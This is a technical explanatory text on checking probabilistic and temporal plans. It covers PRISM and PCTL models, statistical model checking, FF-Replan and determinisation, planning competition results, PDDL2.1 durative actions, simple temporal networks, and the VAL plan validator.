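Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability that a model satisfies a formal property. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to verify algorithms that make random choices. With PRISM and Storm, two widely used tools, the user writes a model and a property, and the tool builds the set of reachable states and solves equations for the probability.

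The following is a PRISM model of the long road, with the driver's policy built in:

```
dtmc

module car
  pos  : [0..4] init 0;
  flat : bool   init false;

  [move]   pos<4 & !flat -> 0.5 : (pos'=pos+1)
                          + 0.5 : (pos'=pos+1) & (flat'=true);
  [change] pos<4 & flat  -> (flat'=false);
  [stay]   pos=4         -> true;
endmodule

label "home" = (pos=4);
```

The keyword `dtmc` stands for discrete-time Markov chain, the model type PRISM's manual recommends when behaviour is purely probabilistic and proceeds in steps. Each command has a condition before the arrow and its possible outcomes after it. The model leaves out the spares because every stop on this road has a spare and the car never returns to a stop.

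Users write properties in a temporal logic, usually PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). Here are two PCTL formulas in PRISM's notation:

```
P>=0.95 [ F "home" ]
P>=0.95 [ !flat U "home" ]
```

`F` means "eventually" and `U` means "until", so the first formula means "with probability at least 0.95, the car eventually gets home". The second means "with probability at least 0.95, the car gets home, and its tyre is never flat before then". *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\** (Das and Prabhakar, 2022) defines "until" as requiring the second condition to hold at some step and the first condition to hold at every step before it. The formula therefore allows a puncture on the last trip, but a car that never gets home does not satisfy it, even if its tyre stays sound.

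On the long road, the first formula is true and the second is false. If the user replaces `P>=0.95` with `P=?`, the tool returns the probabilities, 1 and 0.125. On the short road, both probabilities are 0.25. If a puncture is a hazard and not just a delay, the short road is the better choice even for a driver who can change tyres.

A property can also limit the number of steps. The probability of `F<=5 "home"` on the long road is 0.5, because five actions are enough for four moves and one tyre change, and half of the eight puncture patterns have at most one puncture. With a limit of seven actions, the probability is 1.

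A goal in PPDDL describes only the state to be reached. In *Extending PDDL to model stochastic decision processes*, Younes (2003) proposed using logics from model checking to write probabilistic goals about the whole course of a plan, but PPDDL1.0 doesn't include such goals.

### Checking a policy or finding the best one

PRISM and Storm can also analyse an MDP without a fixed policy. The query `Pmax=? [F "home"]` returns the highest probability of reaching home that any policy can achieve. On the map with both roads, the answer is 1, even if the plan under review takes the short road. To check a particular plan, the user has to apply it to the model first.

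*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the difference with a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. A die decides most moves, but the players sometimes choose which fruit to pick. The best policy for winning the game succeeds with probability 0.631. Volk and colleagues then fixed this policy and calculated the probability that it picks all the cherries in time, which was 0.773. A policy designed for picking the cherries does so with probability 0.912.

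As in the bomb example, the MDP result can overstate the probability of success for an agent that doesn't see the whole state. In a variant of the game, someone randomly steals fruit before play begins. A policy based on what is left on the trees wins with probability 0.666, compared with only 0.660 for a policy without that information.

### Estimating the probability by simulation

A checker can instead run the plan many times in a simulator and count the successes, a method known as statistical model checking. This avoids building the set of all states, but the plan must determine every action because a simulator can't run an MDP without a rule for choosing actions.

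Hoeffding's bound gives a sufficient number of runs. If p is the true success probability and p̂ is the fraction of *n* independent runs that succeed, then the probability that they differ by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the acceptable probability of a larger error, gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of 0.01 with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) requires about 18,400 samples (*n*). One of PRISM's simulation methods uses this type of bound, with the error, confidence and number of samples as its parameters.

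The formula doesn't contain the number of states, so a large model needs no more runs than a small one. With an error of 0.01, raising the confidence to 99% increases the total only to about 26,500 runs. Reducing the error adds far more, because an error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. At 95% confidence, an error of 0.001 takes about 1.8 million.

This makes simulation a poor way to measure rare hazards. If a plan causes an accident once in 100,000 runs, there is about an 83% chance that 18,400 runs will contain no accident. Solving the equations avoids this problem if the numerical method is accurate enough.

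A common shortcut assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. With p near 0.5, it reduces the 18,400 runs to about 9,600. But if the first 100 runs all succeed, the simplest version of this method calculates an error of zero, even though a plan with a success probability of 0.99 has a 37% chance of succeeding 100 times in a row. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) identifies such approximations as a frequent reason simulation tools don't deliver the guarantees they should. Other tools give correct guarantees but use more runs than necessary.

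Often we only need to know whether the success probability is above a threshold. A sequential test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which may be early if the true probability is far from the threshold. As Das and Prabhakar explain, such a test can wrongly reject a system that meets the requirement or wrongly accept one that doesn't. The user limits the probability of each error. For safety checks, a wrong acceptance is usually worse, so it makes sense to give it the tighter limit.

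### How hard is checking compared with finding?

For deterministic plans, checking takes a single pass through the steps, while finding a plan is PSPACE-complete. Uncertainty makes checking harder. Littman and colleagues compare flat models, which list every state, with compact models, which describe states through variables, as PPDDL does after grounding. Their results for plans no larger than the model's description are below, along with earlier results for policies of any size.

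| Type of plan | Model | Checking a given plan | Deciding whether a good enough plan exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | flat | PL-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed list | compact | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Plan with loops | flat | PL-complete | NP-complete |
| Plan with loops | compact | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any policy | flat | – | P-complete |
| Any policy | compact | – | EXP-complete |

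A computer can solve PL problems in polynomial time and can split the work well between processors. A typical PP-complete problem is to decide whether more than half of the possible true/false assignments satisfy a logical formula. NP^PP covers problems that a computer could solve by guessing a plan and then checking it by solving a PP problem. EXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

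In a compact model, checking a list of actions is probably easier than finding one, but it no longer takes just a single quick pass. For plans with loops, checking and finding are in the same complexity class, so checking has no advantage in the worst case. It also has no advantage in flat models if the planner may use any policy, since finding the best policy takes only polynomial time in the number of states.

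The PP result is consistent with the 18,400 simulation runs being quick even in a compact model. The PP problem requires a correct answer even when the success probability differs from the threshold by a tiny amount, which is much harder than estimating the probability to within 0.01.

Exact checking is slow mainly because the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the description, a problem called state explosion. In the long road example, the PRISM model above has 9 reachable states. A direct translation from PPDDL would have 38, because it would also record which spares the driver has used, even at stops the car will never visit again. If the road had 20 stops with spares, the PRISM model would have 43 reachable states and the direct translation about 5.2 million.

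Tools can remove some of this waste automatically. Bisimulation minimisation merges states that behave identically from then on. Volk and colleagues used it to shrink the orchard game by 95%. Decision diagrams store repeated patterns only once, so the game's 44,954 transitions fit in a diagram with 946 nodes. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, researchers have used this approach to analyse models of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10 billion states.

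Planners more often try to avoid examining most states. They start by optimistically assuming that every unexplored state can reach the goal. On the map with two roads, a planner that finds the long-road policy and confirms that its value is 1 can stop, because no other policy can have a higher value.

Klauck and colleagues compared both approaches with limits of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem. With its best basic search method, the planner Probabilistic Fast Downward solved 115 of 157 problems from planning competitions, while Storm solved 71 with its best basic configuration. On 262 problems from model checking, the planner solved 119 and Storm solved 215. In Triangle Tireworld, where a careful driver can always reach the goal, the planner solved all 40 problems and Storm solved 7. These results are for finding the best policy. Checking a policy that is already fixed requires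 only the states that the policy can reach.

### Translating PPDDL for a model checker

PRISM and Storm don't read PPDDL. For their comparison, Klauck and colleagues wrote translators between PPDDL and JANI, a format that several model checkers share. A JANI model consists of variables and automata, which are diagrams of locations and edges. Each edge has a condition and a list of possible outcomes with probabilities, much like a command in PRISM.

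The translation from PPDDL starts by grounding the model. Facts that exclude each other become one variable, so the car's position is a single variable with a value for each stop. Every ground action becomes an edge, with the action's precondition as its condition and the same outcomes. The goal becomes a query for the maximum probability of eventually reaching it. Every policy in one model has a counterpart in the other with the same success probability.

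But the translated file replaces the action schemas with an edge for each relevant ground action, and in the competition problems the JANI files were orders of magnitude larger than the PPDDL files. The translator also doesn't support numeric variables and, like pyRDDLGym, requires a single initial state.

Conditional effects are harder to translate because all their conditions must refer to the state before the action. The translator uses two steps: the first selects the random outcome, and in the second, several automata move simultaneously and apply the effects whose conditions hold. Using two steps doesn't change the probability of eventually reaching the goal, but a property such as `F<=5` would count some actions twice. A user who wants to limit the number of actions would have to count them separately.

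Grounding also hides structure that a model checker could use. In Triangle Tireworld, the spare tyres are independent of one another, but the translated file doesn't show this. When Klauck and colleagues regrouped the variables by hand into one automaton for the car and one for each spare, Storm could solve much larger versions of the problem.

The translation from JANI to PPDDL loses more. It excludes continuous variables, clocks, and automata that synchronise their steps through shared labels. It accepts only queries for the maximum probability of eventually reaching some condition, so it could not translate the "until" formula for the tyre directly. The planners in the comparison couldn't handle numbers, so the translator lists the results of arithmetic as facts, such as `(sum n1 n2 n3)` for 1 + 2 = 3. For one protocol that relies heavily on numbers, Probabilistic Fast Downward ran out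 of memory while grounding each of the eight problems. Storm solved all eight in their original form.

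## Why not ignore the probabilities and replan when something goes wrong?

Calculating a plan's probability of success requires someone to supply a probability for every outcome, and it can take much longer than checking a deterministic plan. An agent that observes what happens could instead plan as if every action had only one possible outcome, carry out the plan, and make a new one whenever something unexpected happens. This approach, called replanning, won the first probabilistic planning competition in 2004, beating planners that took the probabilities into account.

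### How FF-Replan works

The winning program was FF-Replan, which Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe in detail. It relies on FF, a fast planner for deterministic problems, and follows these steps:

1. Convert the PPDDL model into a deterministic one, which is called determinisation.
2. Use FF to find a plan from the current state. For each state that the plan expects to pass through, store the action it takes there.
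3. Take the stored action for the current state and observe the new state.
4. If the new state is a goal, stop. If it has a stored action, return to step 3. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Single-outcome determinisation keeps only one outcome of each probabilistic effect, usually the most likely one. If a trip punctures the tyre with probability 0.15, it never does so in a model that keeps the most likely outcome. FF-Replan used this method in the competition.

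All-outcomes determinisation, which Yoon and his co-authors adopted later, turns each outcome into a separate action. In the tyre example, `move` becomes one action that punctures the tyre and another that doesn't. FF can plan with either one, as if the driver could decide whether the tyre bursts. At execution, the program translates either action back into the original `move`.

With all outcomes included, FF-Replan takes an action only if it begins a sequence with a nonzero chance of reaching the goal. Keeping only the most likely outcome can make a solvable problem look impossible. In Zeno Travel, one of the competition problems, each attempt to finish boarding a plane works with probability 1/20 and otherwise changes nothing. The single-outcome model includes only the failed attempt, so nobody ever boards. That version of FF-Replan failed all 30 runs, while the all-outcomes version kept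 trying and succeeded in all 30.

### The 2004 competition

Younes and colleagues ran the competition through a server that simulated the environment. The server sent the planner a state, the planner replied with an action, and the server randomly chose one of the action's outcomes. Ten planners from seven groups took part. Each had 15 minutes per problem to complete 30 runs, and the teams hadn't seen any of the 20 problems before. The overall score was the reward for reaching the goal minus the cost of the actions. FF-Replan had the highest total, followed by mGPT, which searched the MDP itself.

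Fourteen of the 20 problems came from Blocksworld and Boxworld. In Blocksworld, the planner builds towers, and a block slips onto the table with probability 0.25 whenever the planner picks it up or puts it down. In Boxworld, a truck drives to the wrong city with probability 0.2. After these accidents, the planner needs a few extra actions but can always still reach the goal. Younes and colleagues attribute FF-Replan's win mainly to the large number of such problems. Most planners did better than FF-Replan on the other six problems.

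Three of those six had dead ends. The table shows the number of successful runs out of 30. The all-outcomes results come from tests that Yoon and colleagues ran after the competition. The last column shows the average number of successes the best policy would achieve.

| Problem | Dead end | Single-outcome | All-outcomes | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tireworld | a flat tyre and no spare | 7 | 7 | 17 |
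| Exploding Blocksworld | an explosion destroys the table or a needed block | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Towers of Hanoise | a dropped disk is lost for good | 0 | 11 | 19 |

In Tireworld, the shortest route takes nine trips, and the tyre survives all nine with probability 0.85⁹ ≈ 0.23. FF-Replan succeeded 7 times, which matches this almost exactly. The best policy takes a longer route to collect spare tyres, which raises the probability of success to just over 0.57. mGPT succeeded 16 times.

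In Exploding Blocksworld, a block that hasn't yet exploded does so with probability 0.3 when the planner puts it down, destroying whatever is underneath. The usual method for Blocksworld is to put all the blocks on the table first. After seven blocks, there is a 92% chance that the table has been destroyed. A careful planner sets off each explosion on top of a block it doesn't need. But no other planner in the competition succeeded even once on this problem, so using the probabilities didn't guarantee success.

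Yoon and colleagues also tested the all-outcomes version on the 135 problems from the 2006 competition, which it hadn't entered. It reached the goal in 77% of runs, compared with 54% for the official winner, FPG. Although five of the nine domains had dead ends, FF-Replan came first or second in all nine. Its developers found that many of the Tireworld problems didn't require a careful choice of route, and that FF-Replan had apparently been lucky on some that did. They suggested that future organisers test problems with a replanner while designing them, to make sure it doesn't do well.

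### When replanning comes too late

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out which problems need probabilities. They call a problem "probabilistically interesting" if a planner that determinises it loses information that it needs to do as well as possible. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises their conditions:

- More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
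- Where the paths separate, the agent's choice of action affects which one it follows. If only luck decides, a better planner can't help.
- At some state on the way to the goal, one action has a higher probability of leading to a dead end than another, and the goal is still possible after either action.

Ordinary Blocksworld fails the last condition because it has no dead ends. A problem in which every action is equally likely to end in disaster fails it too, since the agent can't reduce the risk by choosing different actions.

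Their smallest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help always works, because someone will put the ladder back. Climbing down alone takes fewer steps but ends in a fatal fall with probability 0.4. If the planner keeps only the most likely outcome, climbing looks safe. If it keeps all outcomes and looks for the shortest plan, it picks climbing down and treats not falling as something it can choose. Either way, the climber cannot replan after falling.

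Little and Thiébaux also considered a determinisation that keeps some information about the probabilities. It makes each outcome a separate action and gives an outcome with probability p a cost of −log p. Adding these costs corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the most likely successful run. With natural logarithms, climbing has a cost of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and calling for help has a cost of 0, so the planner chooses to call for help.

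This method still fails in the tyre example. A successful run on the short road has three trips, each with an outcome of probability 0.5, so its probability is 1/8. A successful run on the long road has four such trips, so its probability is 1/16. The planner prefers the short road because it looks for the most likely single run and ignores how many other runs also reach the goal. Only two of the eight possible runs on the short road succeed, so the probability of reaching the goal is 0.25, while all 16 runs on the long road succeed, so the probability is 1.

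Both versions of FF-Replan can make the mistake of taking the short road. With all outcomes available, the shortest plan is three moves along that road with no punctures. Half the time, the first move punctures the tyre at a stop without a spare, and FF then finds no plan. The single-outcome version keeps only one of two equally likely outcomes, and its route depends on which one. It takes the short road if it assumes no punctures, and the long road if it assumes that every move causes one, because the short road then looks impossible. Assuming the worse outcome works here, but in Zeno Travel it would leave the passengers waiting at the airport.

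### Planning with more than one outcome in mind

Later planners avoid these mistakes by considering several outcomes before they choose an action. Many of them still replan as they go.

mGPT used labelled real-time dynamic programming (LRTDP), a form of heuristic search on an MDP. It starts with an optimistic estimate of every state's value and simulates runs in which it always takes the action that currently looks best. At each state it visits, it recalculates the value from the estimates for the possible next states. Once the values of a state and of everything reachable from it under the current policy have stopped changing by more than a small amount, it labels the state as solved and doesn't examine it again.

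In the tyre example, both roads start with a value of 1. If a simulated run down the short road ends with a flat tyre at the first stop, the value of that state drops to 0. The short road's value then falls to at most 0.5, so the next run takes the long road.

Hindsight optimisation keeps the fast deterministic planner but doesn't let it choose the outcomes. Yoon and colleagues' version draws a random number for each future time step, and these numbers determine what every action will do at that step. It solves the resulting deterministic problem, records the first action of the plan and repeats this with new numbers. The agent then takes the action recorded most often. In the tyre example, the planner chooses the short road in the quarter of sampled futures where it works. Only the long road works in the other three quarters, so the agent takes the long road.

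However, each of these plans relies on knowing the future. For example, a driver might reach a junction with two roads, each independently blocked with probability 0.5, and get stuck if they enter a blocked one. At least one road is clear in 75% of futures, so a planner with hindsight succeeds 75% of the time, but a real driver has to guess and gets through only half the time. A planner that compares average success in hindsight will therefore prefer the junction to another route that works 60% of the time.

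A simpler improvement is policy rollout. The program simulates each available action many times, lets FF-Replan choose all the later actions, and compares the average results. Yoon and colleagues built a prototype and found that it did significantly better than plain FF-Replan on the 2006 version of Exploding Blocksworld.

PROST uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures by simulation. The tree alternates between the agent's choices and the random outcomes that follow. At each choice, the basic algorithm, UCT, picks the action with the highest value of

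average result + C √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of times the search has visited this choice, n is the number of times it has tried this action, and C is a constant. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, so it continues to explore while spending most of its time on actions that have worked well. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates approach the true values of the best policy. After taking an action, PROST searches again from the new state.

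PROST also uses determinisation. *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan* (Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner, 2024) reports that PROST gets its initial estimates from a single-outcome version of the problem, so that its first simulations aren't random. It also detects dead ends and ignores actions that have no effect in the current situation.

Gimelfarb and his co-authors compared PROST with GurobiPlan, a replanner that replaces each random quantity with its average, so that a 0.5 chance of a puncture becomes the number 0.5. A score of 0 meant doing no better than acting randomly or doing nothing, and 1 meant matching the best result by any planner in the comparison. With five seconds per decision, GurobiPlan averaged 0.36 on Triangle Tireworld and PROST averaged 0.99. On Navigation, which the competition organisers designed to trap planners that keep only the most likely outcome, GurobiPlan averaged 0.37 and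 PROST 0.96. GurobiPlan did better on Academic Advising, where a student must work through a long chain of prerequisites, averaging 0.79 against PROST's 0.38, although the uncertainty in both averages was large. A planner that ignores the probabilities can still do better if the main difficulty is finding any route to the goal.

### Keeping the outcomes without the numbers

Nondeterministic planning lists the possible outcomes of each action but gives them no probabilities. In the PDDL notation for such problems, `(oneof (flat) (and))` means that the tyre may or may not burst. Planners in this field distinguish three kinds of solution:

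| Solution | Requirement | Example | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least one possible run reaches the goal | taking the short road | above 0 |
| Strong cyclic | whatever happens, the goal remains reachable under the policy | trying to build a sand castle until it stands | 1 |
| Strong | every run reaches the goal within a fixed number of steps | taking the long road and changing flat tyres | 1, within that number of steps |

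The last column applies to models with finitely many states in which every listed outcome has a fixed, nonzero probability. A strong cyclic solution needs this assumption because it may have to repeat an action many times. If a key is permanently jammed, trying it again will never open the door, so a model that gives each attempt a fresh chance of success is wrong.

FF-Replan's all-outcomes plans are weak solutions. Some nondeterministic planners turn such plans into strong cyclic ones by replanning before execution. They find a weak plan, look for outcomes it doesn't cover, and plan again from each of those. If there is no plan from one of them, they forbid the action that led there and try again. In the tyre example, such a planner first chooses the short road, then finds that a puncture at the first stop can't be repaired. It switches to the long road, which is the right choice, without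 knowing how likely a puncture is.

But often no policy can guarantee success. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) point out in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* that many problems have unavoidable dead ends, for example when actions can fail or resources are limited. In Towers of Hanoise, every move may lose a disk, so all solutions are weak. Moving one disk at a time succeeds with probability 0.39, and always moving two at once succeeds with probability 0.37. Switching from one to two after moving the largest disk succeeds with probability 0.62, but a planner needs the probabilities to identify this strategy as better.

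When strong solutions exist, probabilities can help choose between them. The algorithm in *Strong Probabilistic Planning*, by Pereira, de Barros and Cozman, first removes the actions that lead to cycles or dead ends. This leaves an MDP in which every policy is strong and has the best possible worst case. The algorithm then uses the probabilities to find the policy with the best expected result.

### The competitions after FF-Replan

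Later competition organisers responded to FF-Replan by including more problems with avoidable dead ends. The table lists the winners for fully observable problems.

| Year | Language | Winner | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | PPDDL | FF-Replan | determinisation and replanning |
| 2006 | PPDDL | FPG | learning a policy by following gradients |
| 2008 | PPDDL | RFF | determinisation, with plans for likely surprises made in advance |
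| 2011 | RDDL | PROST | Monte Carlo tree search |
| 2014 | RDDL | PROST | Monte Carlo tree search |
| 2018 | RDDL | Prost-DD | a variant of PROST |
| 2023 | extended RDDL | DiSProD | following gradients through approximate distributions |

Determinisation remained competitive after its weaknesses were known, as in the planner RFF (Robust-FF). RFF builds up a policy from deterministic plans until the estimated chance of meeting an unplanned state is small. Schmalz notes in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* that such replanners find a usable solution very quickly but can't guarantee that it is the best one or that it will reach the goal.

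The 2023 competition was the latest with a probabilistic track. It moved from purely discrete problems to mostly continuous or mixed ones, such as heating buildings and steering drones. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports that 29 competitors signed up, four qualified and only DiSProD completed a final submission that the organisers could evaluate. Its victory is therefore little evidence of how it compares with other teams' methods. DiSProD had the best score on 18 of the 40 problems, counting ties. One of the organisers' two baselines, a version of JaxPlan that followed a fixed list of actions, had the best score on 15.

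Gimelfarb and colleagues later let JaxPlan replan after each action. With five seconds per decision, it scored higher than DiSProD on six of the seven domains they tested, and both scored 0 on the seventh. JaxPlan samples random outcomes when it plans, so this result supports replanning but doesn't support ignoring the probabilities.

### When a deterministic check is enough

Replanning works well when the agent can see that something has gone wrong, has time to make a new plan and can still reach the goal. If the model is finite and correct, and the goal is reachable from every state the agent might enter, an agent that replans with all outcomes included will eventually reach it with probability 1. A household robot that sometimes drops a plastic cup may need only a deterministic check of its plan and another check after each surprise.

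Testing for this condition doesn't require probabilities. A checker can list every outcome of each action in the plan and use an ordinary planner to find out whether the goal is still reachable from each resulting state. If the goal is unreachable from any of them, the plan needs a closer look before anyone carries it out. The checker would also have to examine the new plans the agent might make after an unexpected outcome.

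A deterministic validator that assumes no punctures would accept both roads in the tyre example, and a preference for shorter plans would favour the short one. This danger applies to plans from any source, including a language model. Nondeterministic planning is enough to reject the short road because a completely safe alternative exists. If every route has some risk, at least rough probabilities are needed to choose the safest one or to check whether a plan meets a required probability of success, such as 95%.

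Probabilities can also matter when there are no dead ends, because recovering from a surprise may greatly reduce the reward. For the reward version of Tireworld, Younes and colleagues calculate that the best policy earns an expected reward of just under 45. A driver who takes the shortest route and calls for roadside assistance after every puncture has an expected reward of −29.

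## How does PDDL describe time, and how is a timed plan checked?

In the models described so far, actions take no time and happen one after another. Many real plans depend on timing, as when someone can carry a box through a door only while someone else holds the door open. PDDL2.1, which Fox and Long designed for the 2002 planning competition, gives actions durations and lets them overlap. A plan becomes a schedule, and a checker has to test the timing of the actions as well as their order.

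### Numbers

PDDL2.1 also adds numeric fluents, which are quantities that actions can change. Conditions can compare them, as in `(>= (fuel-level car) 30)`, and effects can assign, increase, decrease or scale them. Numbers can't be arguments of an action, so a modeller can't write "fly at altitude *x*" for an arbitrary *x*. This restriction keeps the set of ground actions finite.

Numeric variables in PDDL make planning undecidable, which means no program can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. Checking a given plan is still easy, because the checker only has to run it.

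In the simpler version of the language, a number changes only at the start or end of an action, even if the real quantity changes gradually. Fox and Long advise modellers to subtract the resources an action uses when the action starts, and to add those it produces when it ends. Suppose a rover has 10 units of energy, a drive uses 8, and a dig during the drive uses 5. If the model subtracts the 8 units when the drive ends, the rover seems to have enough energy when the dig starts, but it finishes with −3 units. If the model subtracts them when the drive starts, only 2 units are left and a checker rejects the dig.

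### Actions that take time

Here are two durative actions:

```
(:durative-action hold-door
  :parameters (?d - door)
  :duration   (= ?duration 8)
  :condition  (at start (not (open ?d)))
  :effect     (and (at start (open ?d))
                   (at end (not (open ?d)))))

(:durative-action carry
  :parameters (?b - box ?d - door)
  :duration   (= ?duration 5)
  :condition  (and (at start (outside ?b))
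                   (over all (open ?d)))
  :effect     (and (at start (not (outside ?b)))
                   (at end (inside ?b))))
```

Every condition has a label. An `at start` condition must hold when the action begins, an `at end` condition must hold when it finishes, and an `over all` condition, also called an invariant, must hold in between. Effects happen only at the start or the end. A modeller can give a range of durations instead of a fixed one, and the plan then specifies the exact duration.

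Each line of a plan gives a start time, a ground action and a duration in square brackets:

```
0: (hold-door front) [8]
2: (carry box front) [5]
```

The goal is `(inside box)`. No plan that runs the two actions one after the other can reach it, because the door is open only while `hold-door` is running. *Efficient Temporal Piecewise-Linear Numeric Planning with Lazy Consistency Checking* (2021) uses the term "required concurrency" for problems whose solutions all involve overlapping actions.

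Fox and Long also require a plan to include the end of every action it starts. For example, a plan can't use `hold-door` to reach the goal `(open front)`, because the door closes again before the plan is over.

### Checking the schedule

Fox and Long define a valid timed plan by turning it into a plan without durations. A checker can follow the same steps:

1. Split each durative action into two instantaneous ones, known as snap actions. One has the `at start` conditions and effects, and the other has the `at end` ones.
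2. Sort the times at which snap actions occur. These are the plan's happenings.
3. Halfway between each pair of neighbouring happenings, add a test of the invariants of every action that is running.
4. Go through the list in order. At each happening, test the conditions, make sure that simultaneous snap actions don't conflict, and apply the effects.
5. Test the goal in the final state.

If `carry` starts at minute 2, the happenings are at minutes 0, 2, 7 and 8:

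| Minute | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the door isn't open | the door opens |
| 1 | no invariants to test | |
| 2 | the box is outside | the box is no longer outside |
| 4.5 | the door is open, as `carry` requires | |
| 7 | no conditions to test | the box is inside |
| 7.5 | no invariants to test | |
| 8 | no conditions to test | the door closes |

All the tests succeed and the box ends up inside, so the plan is valid.

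If `carry` starts at minute 4, the happenings are at minutes 0, 4, 8 and 9. The test at minute 6 succeeds, but the test at minute 8.5 fails because the door is closed while `carry` is still running, so the plan is invalid. A checker without the invariant test would accept the plan, since every `at start` condition holds and the box is inside at minute 9.

One test between neighbouring happenings is enough, because nothing in this model changes between them.

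### Two things at the same moment

If `carry` starts at minute 3, it ends at minute 8, exactly when the door closes. This plan is valid because an `over all` condition doesn't apply at the first and last instants of an action. Fox and Long chose this rule so that, for example, a truck can drive away at the moment loading finishes. If the door must also be open at those two instants, the modeller has to add `(at start (open ?d))` and `(at end (open ?d))`.

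With these extra conditions, starting `carry` at minute 3 becomes invalid. The end of `carry` would read the fact `open` at the same moment as the end of `hold-door` changes it. Fox and Long forbid this under a rule they call "no moving targets". Write pre(*a*) for the atoms that appear in the conditions of a snap action *a*. Two snap actions *a* and *b* can happen simultaneously only if

pre(a) ∩ (add(b) ∪ del(b)) = ∅ and add(a) ∩ del(b) = ∅

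and the same is true with *a* and *b* exchanged. Numbers have a similar rule, except that two actions may increase or decrease the same number at once.

The rule is deliberately strict so that a checker doesn't have to try every possible order of simultaneous actions. For example, if one action needs "p or q" and another deletes p, they can't happen together, even when q is true and the deletion would do no harm.

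The definition requires some time between conflicting snap actions but doesn't specify how much. Plan files contain rounded decimals, so Fox and Long accept a small tolerance, ε, and also use it as the minimum separation. If ε is 0.01 minutes, `carry` with the extra conditions can start at any time from minute 0.01 to minute 2.99.

The original definition also requires the first action to start after time 0, because the initial state holds at time 0. Some later definitions allow it to start at time 0, as in this example.

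### The same plan as a simple temporal network

A simple temporal network describes a schedule as a set of time points and limits on the differences between them. Each limit has the form l ≤ Y − X ≤ u, where X and Y are time points. With H for `hold-door` and C for `carry`, the door example looks like this:

```
H_start --[8, 8]--> H_end      hold-door lasts 8 minutes
C_start --[5, 5]--> C_end      carry lasts 5 minutes
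H_start --[0, ∞)--> C_start    carry can't start before the door opens
C_end   --[0, ∞)--> H_end      carry can't end after the door closes
```

The possible start times come from shortest paths in a graph where each limit, written as an upper bound Y − X ≤ w, is an arrow from X to Y with length w. For example, the lower limit of 5 on the duration of `carry` becomes an arrow of length −5 from C_end to C_start. The shortest path from H_start to C_start has length 8 + 0 − 5 = 3, so `carry` must start within 3 minutes of the door opening.

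Fixing the start at minute 4 adds an arrow of length −4 from C_start back to H_start. The arrows now form a loop with a total length of 8 + 0 − 5 − 4 = −1. A negative total means that no schedule meets all the limits, and here the plan is one minute too late. If the start is at minute 2, the total is +1 and the schedule works. If `carry` took 9 minutes, there would be a negative loop no matter when it started.

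Standard shortest-path algorithms find such loops quickly, even in large networks. They also give the full range of possible times for each time point, so whoever carries out the plan can adjust the schedule without rechecking it from the beginning. This method works when durations are known or can be chosen, but uncertain durations need a stronger test, which the next section describes.

A planner or checker first has to work out that `carry` must fit inside `hold-door`, because the network contains no facts about doors or boxes. If two people held the door at different times, `carry` could fit inside either period, and each choice would need its own network.

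### Continuous change, processes and events

The fullest version of PDDL2.1 lets numbers change while an action is running. The symbol `#t` stands for the time since the action started, so a flight can have this effect:

```
(decrease (fuel-level ?p) (* #t (fuel-consumption-rate ?p)))
```

Suppose a plane holds 100 units of fuel, burns 10 per minute and flies for 15 minutes. It would run out after 10 minutes, and flying any longer would violate the invariant that fuel can't be negative. If it refuels in the air at minute 8, the level rises from 20 to 100 and the plane lands with 30. A model that subtracted all 150 units at landing would give −50 for the flight with refueling.

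Testing an invariant once between happenings no longer works in general. A quantity that follows t² − 4t + 3 is positive at t = 0 and t = 4 but negative between t = 1 and t = 3. The checker has to find where the curve crosses zero, which is easy for straight lines and parabolas but can be very hard for other functions.

PDDL+ separates continuous change from the agent's actions. A process changes numbers for as long as its condition holds, and an event happens as soon as its condition becomes true. As Fox and Long explain, either an action or an event can start or stop a process. For example, a door might close by itself after 8 minutes:

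```
(:process timer-runs
  :parameters   (?d - door)
  :precondition (open ?d)
  :effect       (increase (timer ?d) (* #t 1)))

(:event door-closes
  :parameters   (?d - door)
  :precondition (and (open ?d) (>= (timer ?d) 8))
  :effect       (not (open ?d)))
```

A plan for this model lists only the agent's actions, such as pressing a button that opens the door and resets the timer. The checker has to calculate when the door will close and test whether `carry` has finished by then.

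### What VAL checks

The best-known plan validator for PDDL is VAL, a C++ program that Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe in *VAL*. Automatic validation was essential for the 2002 competition, which produced about 5,000 plans. VAL runs a plan on the model and checks that conditions and invariants hold, that actions don't conflict, and that the plan reaches the goal. The user can set ε. According to King's College London's page *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, VAL handles durative actions, continuous effects, processes, events, and PDDL3's constraints on the course of a plan.

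### Checking the checker

In 2018, Abdulaziz and Lammich reported several bugs in the plan validator VAL in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*. The most serious was that VAL confused atoms such as `(P OA OB)` and `(P O AOB)`, which look the same without the spaces. They used this to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans that contained an action with no preconditions. The competition problems had revealed neither of these errors, though VAL crashed on 111 of them.

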